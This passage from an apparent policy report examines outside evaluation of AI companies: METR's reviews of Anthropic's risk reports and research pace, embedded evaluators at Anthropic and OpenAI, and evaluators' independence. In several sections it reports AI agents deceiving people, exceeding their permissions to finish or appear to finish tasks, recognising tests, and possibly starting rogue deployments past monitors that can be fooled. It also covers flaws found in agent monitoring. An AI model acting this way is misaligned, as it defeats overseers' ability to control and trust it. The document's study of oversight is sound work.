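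In the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold", METR's name for the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

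The disagreement was over whether the pace of progress had doubled. In the public report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2".

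At 1.97 times the normal pace, two years of progress take about 371 days (730.5 ÷ 1.97), less than a week longer than at twice the normal pace. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. "Less than 2" was a fair report of the central estimate, but it made the question sound settled when Anthropic's own researchers considered it open.

METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not, as of July. The two organisations were fairly close on the facts and differed more over how plainly to tell the public about the doubt.

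Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's determination stands when a reviewer disagrees about this threshold. The policy names nobody to settle the dispute, and a reviewer's opinion does not trigger the fuller records, alignment assessments and security research that Anthropic plans for a crossed threshold. Zinner reports that in that case Anthropic also plans to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. If the models had crossed the threshold by July, these measures were late, and METR could not make Anthropic start them.

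Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, five days after METR published. It said in a securities filing that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy permits this because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. Anthropic did not concede METR's point about July in the filing. It said the determination was not based on observations of current models, and a day earlier it had published its judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

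It is hard to say whether the review had any influence. Anthropic warned on 2 November, before METR's review was public, that it might soon meet the threshold. But it must have seen METR's text by then or soon after in order to redact it. Anthropic had also been acknowledging more of the reviewers' concern in its filings. According to Zinner, it warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened to it before.

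Outsiders can check the new determination even less than the old one. METR could examine data about the acceleration up to July, but the November determination depends on forecasts, and Anthropic did not let METR share the company's forecasts for future models. In the filing, Anthropic does not name the models or say how much faster it expects progress to become. An external review is compulsory if a model is "highly capable". It is unclear whether a determination about the company's overall pace puts any existing model in that category, since Anthropic denies that its newest released model meets the threshold.

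### The Frontier Risk Report

A reviewer who grades a company's argument can assess only the dangers the company chose to write about. METR has also written its own risk assessment. In late 2025, it set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry (METR, 2025). METR published the first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, based on work in February and March. The report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models.

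METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR assessed what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR was worried about a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

To assess the agents' abilities, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When success was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a rogue deployment would need most.

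METR based its assessment of agents' motives mainly on real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately, and on agents' cheating in its own tasks. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' propensities or to staged demonstrations. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

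The evidence on safeguards was mixed. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read it would probably detect a plan. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

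This conclusion is more useful than a time horizon or a survey grade because it describes a specific bad outcome and the point at which people could still stop it. Its reassuring half depends on somebody looking, since an agent that could not survive an investigation might still do damage if nothing prompts the company to investigate. The conclusions also concern AI companies in general, so readers cannot tell whose monitoring was weakest, and no single company has to answer for them.

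### What a review can miss

Reviewers found three things that no test of Opus 4.6 could have revealed: an employee had left a question unanswered, the lowest box on a form went up to 50%, and Anthropic was less sure about the pace of its research in private than in public. They found these because they had the documents and asked how the company got from its evidence to its conclusion.

Reviewers have much more trouble finding what the company does not know. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, and Anthropic judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher as a result. A reviewer could not have found that gap by reading the company's description of its classifiers, but might have found it by sending forbidden requests to the product, as the UK AI Security Institute did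 with ChatGPT agent.

A review is also limited to the subjects the company's report covers, and may not assess all of them. METR did not assess the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. Anthropic's August report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, which thezvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A tester free to choose what to examine could try the model on a simulated network.

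Reviewers also benefit from running their own tests. METR could accept the February report's conclusion partly because it had measured Opus 4.6 itself.

An easy improvement would be to show reviewers the survey questions before employees answer them. METR saw the questions only afterward, when it could only discount the result. Had it seen them earlier, as the gpt-oss reviewers saw OpenAI's method before the final training run, it could have asked for a "less than 1%" option.

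## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator works inside the AI company, with access close to an employee's. One at Anthropic could have asked to see the company's staff survey before employees answered it. Embedded evaluators may also be able to study unreleased models, read records of how staff use them, and test the systems that monitor them. They cannot stop a release at Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies can remove confidential evidence before publication.

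### The argument for embedding

The argument starts with a claim METR made in January 2025, that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Cars and medicines are tested before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model could endanger the public while still inside the company if thieves stole its weights, an employee misused it, or it pursued goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to another computer. METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from sale, but someone may still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. The usual example of harm before release is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

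The danger also depends on the company's procedures. Apollo Research's examples are whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who can only send the model questions learns little about either. A test in the last days before launch misses both the months of internal use and the precautions around it. Apollo adds that models may recognise tests. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid this by reading records of a model's ordinary work, which looks less like a test.

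These points show that a late test is not enough, but they don't show that outsiders have to work inside the company. In 2025, METR started from much the same premises and concluded instead that companies should forecast their models' abilities, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, protect the weights, monitor their own agents, publish their policies and protect whistleblowers. A company could do nearly all of this without embedding outsiders. Embedding them becomes necessary only if the public also has good reason not to rely on the company's own account. The public has some reason, since METR found that Anthropic expressed less certainty about the pace of research in its private Risk Report than in the public one.

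METR did not want to abandon tests before release, which can still prevent customers from misusing a model.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. In the passage, which SE Gyges quotes in full, the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable.

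Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR access to its internal tools and systems. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six-member team with equipment and workspace. A Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team can use the tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

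*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's review in May, which Anthropic could have blocked. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive material. If a company requires enough redactions, the evaluator can publish its conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

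Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

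### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR published its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's commitment and was mostly complete when Anthropic announced the October terms. The assessment shows what outsiders can learn from deep access, but it does not fully test the new arrangement.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa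 notes.

METR's main published measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
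| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. METR judged that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and at the low end of the resulting estimates there is hardly any acceleration. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

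METR had scores and dates for unreleased models, which outsiders who see only launches lack. With only the public models, as Mowshowitz points out, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. METR could also date each model from the day most employees could use it, which put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

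METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

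AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What readers can conclude despite the redactions

METR controlled its methods and conclusions. As in METR's November review of the Risk Report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The items METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks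 and forecasts.

Because of this right, readers know that METR relied on evidence beyond the benchmark analysis, roughly what kind, and for which conclusions. Otherwise, the published report would look like a benchmark analysis with a very wide range and a conclusion more confident than the analysis supports.

Outside readers still cannot check the redacted evidence. The benchmark analysis gives them fair reason to think Anthropic's progress has sped up, by somewhere between very little and nearly threefold. They depend largely on METR for the claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no bottleneck is in sight. They have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

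Readers can still do useful calculations with the published figures. Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Anthropic's own example of a doubled pace shows the reasoning:

1. At twice the pace, the effective scale of training grows 81 times in a year instead of 9.
2. If computing power still grows only its usual 3 times, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3) instead of the usual 3 times. That is three normal years of improvement in one (3³).
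3. Suppose that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments are equally important. With no extra computing power, making algorithms improve 3 times as fast then takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra used a range of two to three times in the second step, which gives four to nine times as much labour. She raised this to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and Cotra considers her own figure very uncertain. Her result also depends on the starting point. If the overall pace were 1.4 times the old one, the same three steps would give only about 3 times as much labour. Readers cannot tell from the public evidence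 which starting point is right.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

McCandlish's second reason has some merit, because evidence about what speeds up AI research may also show others how to speed it up, and a company worried about the pace should not publish that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which ones the safety reason would justify. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to put a time limit on redactions. Anthropic could accept this without giving up much, because evidence about the research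 methods of October 2026 will probably be of little use to competitors within a year or two. Mowshowitz supports a different remedy, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Amodei's commitment prompted similar promises. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites Elon Musk's, Demis Hassabis's (Google DeepMind) and Satya Nadella's (Microsoft) calls for embedded evaluation. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access.

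OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November that give evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The wording supports him, because an employee-level evaluator could follow an unexpected lead into another team's records, while one with access to selected records may have to ask for more.

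Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample relevant checkpoints and read training records, so its assessment starts much earlier than a test of a finished model would. The other two organisations are Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work.

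METR had already tested OpenAI's monitoring in a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Outsiders without access to the monitoring system could not have found these weaknesses, however well they tested the models.

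Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Its terms differ from those of METR's assessment at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR's research assessment at Anthropic | Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people | Six |
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months |
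| Access | Internal data and interviews; no use of unreleased models | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

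Under an unusual rule, Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee's careless remark turns out to be wrong. It also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, which is that employees may mention problems nobody has written down.

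### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title and asks how to ensure that embedded evaluation produces useful results. METR's experience supports the distinction between access and evidence. It had more internal data than outsiders usually see, but it could not narrow its estimate beyond a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks were close to saturated, the causes were hard to separate, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. More access would not necessarily have solved these problems. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access.

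But evaluators cannot get some evidence without access, including the scores of unreleased models and the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The objection works better as a warning against treating evaluators' presence inside a company as a safety result than as an argument against embedding them.

Apollo Research, which wants to do this work, gives a similar warning in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It says embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about AI development. Even with enough access and resources, evaluators depend on the company to act on their findings, and neither company has promised to delay a model because of them.

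In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to describe embedded evaluators' work as "verifying" or "auditing". An auditor needs clear claims and an agreed standard, but the science of losing control of AI is young, and companies' claims about it are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate important questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

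Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. First, competitors could learn from each other's safety methods, which are socially and legally difficult to share in private. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but would gain less than company employees from moving fast. Third, readers could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

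She accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust them on difficult scientific judgments. Her own employer's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later fell well short of that standard. When she wrote about it in November, she had to tell readers that the public version omitted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

The subject of an investigation may explain much of the difference. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret that incident about as well as she can. Companies have a much weaker excuse for redacting evidence about incidents and monitoring than about research methods, because details of a failure mostly help other companies avoid it, while details of faster research help them speed up their own.

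Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which is closer to auditing. Its OpenAI pilot partly answers Cotra's complaint about vagueness. One clear attempt by a model to subvert its developers during internal use would disprove the claim that this has never happened. The claim that training did not encourage such behaviour is much harder to disprove, because evaluators would first have to agree on what counts as encouragement. Starting from claims also keeps evaluators focused on questions somebody has already thought to ask. METR's assessment of Anthropic was more like the open investigation Cotra wants, though without the openness about evidence.

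### The comparison with bank supervisors

The obvious problem with Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors is that METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank supervisor acts for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. A bank cannot withdraw a supervisor's access because it dislikes the questions. SE Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

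METR's research assessment shows how much its access depended on Anthropic's consent. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion, so this does not show that the company was hiding an unwelcome result. Still, Amodei had presented embedded evaluators as a way to verify promises about the pace of AI development, and these are hard to verify without knowing how a company uses its computing power. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

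In Amodei's defence, he described evaluators who verify, report and help assess, and did not claim that they could give Anthropic orders. METR has not claimed such a role either. In its 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR did publish something inconvenient for Anthropic in November, when it said it was plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

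Evaluators inside an AI company are reasonably comparable to bank examiners in where they sit and what they can look at, but not in their authority. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would make the two roles somewhat more alike. They include prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. A company could agree to all of these in a contract, but unlike a bank, it could also decline to renew the contract.

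## How independent can an evaluator be of the company it evaluates?

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company in other ways. The company may choose the evaluator, set the question, decide what the evaluator sees, approve what it publishes and later hire its staff. Any of these can bias a finding, and fixing one does little to fix the others. No organisation that tests unreleased models at OpenAI or Anthropic is fully independent, because each needs the company's permission to test.

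### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to keep its clients happy. It can do so without falsifying anything, for example by describing a doubtful result mildly or ending an investigation a day early.

METR avoids fees from AI companies. Foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support it, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it has little need for developers' money. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. SE Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and thinks METR's free tokens would be worth many millions of dollars.

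METR can't test a model without using it, so free tokens during an evaluation are hard to object to, but free tokens for other research are closer to a gift. In an earlier statement about its funding, METR gave free access as an example of its conflicting incentives.

METR also used to be open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. At Transluce, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded pilot, 32% of revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, so a ban on company money alone would not have covered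 any of this 38%.

Those donations came without restrictions, and Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control. It also publishes the proportions every year, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. Still, people who work at Anthropic have an interest in Anthropic's success, and they can stop donating.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market value. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

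OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This rule protects an assessor's fee for the current report but not for the next one, because OpenAI can hire somebody else.

Apollo's second commercial interest is Watcher, a monitoring product it offers. One of Apollo's tasks in the OpenAI pilot is to find out whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers. A report that such reasoning is hard to detect might help to sell monitoring tools, but Apollo might also want to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it hoped to sell Watcher to the company. Nothing suggests that either consideration has affected Apollo's work, but the parts of its conflict-of-interest policy that it published in 2025 don't mention product sales.

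Of the third-party evaluators, Accenture has the closest documented business relationship with a company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly for its embedded evaluations. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

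Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, so in that sense it may meet this standard. But the people at Faculty who run the project have much more to lose than the whole firm does. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the models. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. When it announced the partnership, it said that the funding should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which yet exists for this work.

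Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is less strict about who can review the company's Risk Reports. A team that earned 90% of its income from Anthropic and similar companies could qualify.

Taxpayers fund AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither has to please a client. They may still feel pressure from ministers or officials who want AI companies to invest and grow.

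### Who chooses the evaluator

A company can get a biased report from honest evaluators by choosing carefully among them. Suppose that five teams could estimate how much AI has sped up a company's research, and that the true answer is 2 times. Each team has its own habits of judgment, so some lean high and others low. If their estimates follow a normal distribution around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.4, the lowest of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too low:

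2.0 − (1.16 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5

A company that knew which team tended to give the lowest estimates could hire it and expect an answer of about 1.5, while a team chosen at random would give 2.0 on average. Conflict-of-interest rules would not prevent this, because no team has a conflict and each believes its own estimate. In practice the effect would be smaller, because companies can't know the teams' tendencies exactly, but they can get some idea of them from what each team has published.

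OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, a concern that experts raise in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Letting someone else choose would remove the resulting bias. A company that keeps the choice could reduce the bias by hiring several evaluators, announcing each one at the start and letting all of them publish. It could not then commission five reports and show the public only the most favorable one.

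### Who sets the question

Readers can mistake a true answer to a narrow question for a broader reassurance. METR's reassurance about GPT-5, for example, concerned a much higher level of ability than OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI also did not ask the reviewers of gpt-oss whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

OpenAI has since published its own list of what outsiders should examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the list has four areas and seven principles. Publishing the list lets readers see what is missing from it, but a company is likely to list the dangers it already knows about.

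The assessments in OpenAI's embedded pilot also have defined subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Someone outside the company ought to examine this, but finding that the tests are good would not show that OpenAI acts on their results.

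Evaluators could limit this bias by reserving part of their time for questions they choose themselves. They could also publish the questions they proposed that the company refused. METR did something like this when it disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power.

### Who controls access and publication

Access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models has little to study if companies withdraw its access, however well its donors fund it. METR has acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access. The pressure may be stronger on a nonprofit such as METR than on Accenture, which has plenty of other work.

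The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either might protect trade secrets, but employees would probably speak less frankly to an evaluator with a colleague watching. The second measure would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to compare that company's practices with those of the rest of the industry.

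A company that controls publication can bias what the public learns even if it has no influence on the evaluator's conclusions. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies were afraid of revealing trade secrets, and another source said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced terms under which it cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

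OpenAI's principles also give the company time to fix problems that assessors find before the assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a threshold determination was wrong, because nobody can exploit that finding and the public may need to know quickly. A fixed deadline would prevent the repair period from delaying publication indefinitely.

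Evaluators can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about this, but they can hold it to a specific statement.

### Friends, spouses and future employers

People tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt, and few want to offend a company that might soon hire them. These biases can go unnoticed, even by the people who have them.

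METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a fair answer about the investigation, but it leaves open what the investigator should work on next.

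Staff also move between the companies and the evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman also notes that one evaluator on METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published in November, was in talks with the company about a job. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive to please a potential employer, and a stricter policy would have taken the evaluator off the project.

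People who have worked at a company often know best where its problems might be. METR has said that it competes with the companies for researchers, at a time when company pay is rising steeply. If evaluators refused to hire anyone with recent industry experience, they would lose some of their best candidates. A narrower rule could bar people only from evaluations of a recent or prospective employer. OpenAI says the protocols for its embedded pilot include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

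### The evaluators compared

The table lists these conditions for the main evaluators. Every row includes the company's consent because even government institutes test unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models with the company's cooperation. A dash means that the point is unclear from the evaluators' and companies' published terms and from reporting on them.

| Evaluator | Money | Selection and access | Publication | Scope | Personal and business ties |
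|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No company money; free tokens; no donations from frontier company staff | Company's consent | Anthropic may redact; OpenAI approves reports on unreleased models | METR's own methods; companies can decline requests | Disclosed social ties; staff moves in both directions possible |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market-rate fees | Company's consent | OpenAI may redact confidential information in the pilot | Four agreed claims in the pilot | Offers a monitoring product; excludes staff with a financial interest |
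| Transluce | 38% of 2025 revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI staff; no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Company's consent | — | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations in the pilot | Excludes staff with a significant financial interest |
| SecureBio | — | Company's consent | OpenAI's general terms require approval | Mainly biological risks | — |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays directly | Company's consent | — | Model tests, alignment assessments and safeguards at Anthropic | Largest user of Claude Code |
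| AISI and CAISI | Government | Company's consent | — | Mainly capabilities and safeguards | — |

Among the private organisations, METR is the most financially independent of the companies it evaluates, and Accenture is the least (second column). METR's financial independence gives it no advantage in the third column, where all of them are in the same position.

### The sceptics and the replies

SE Gyges argues that METR would fail the legal independence test for accountants. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict, and similar ties between the two firms' managers would also matter. Anthropic's policy for reviewers of its Risk Reports bars romantic partners and housemates but does not mention former ones.

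SE Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to people with an interest in Anthropic. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

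Another objection is that METR is too small. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. SE Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the argument about money and staff to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve members include METR and Transluce. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators had the same relationship with BP and Shell. He then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

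Political critics have a different worry. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, and that METR staff have also been attacked for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as a possible threat to human survival. Evaluators friendly with Anthropic might play down a danger in its models, while those who entered the field because they fear AI might exaggerate one, especially if their donors share the fear. These opposite biases might partly cancel out, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

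The evaluators can best defend their independence by pointing to the unfavorable findings they have published. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and later thought it plausible that the company had crossed its AI research threshold by July. METR also found weaknesses in the systems that monitor agents inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

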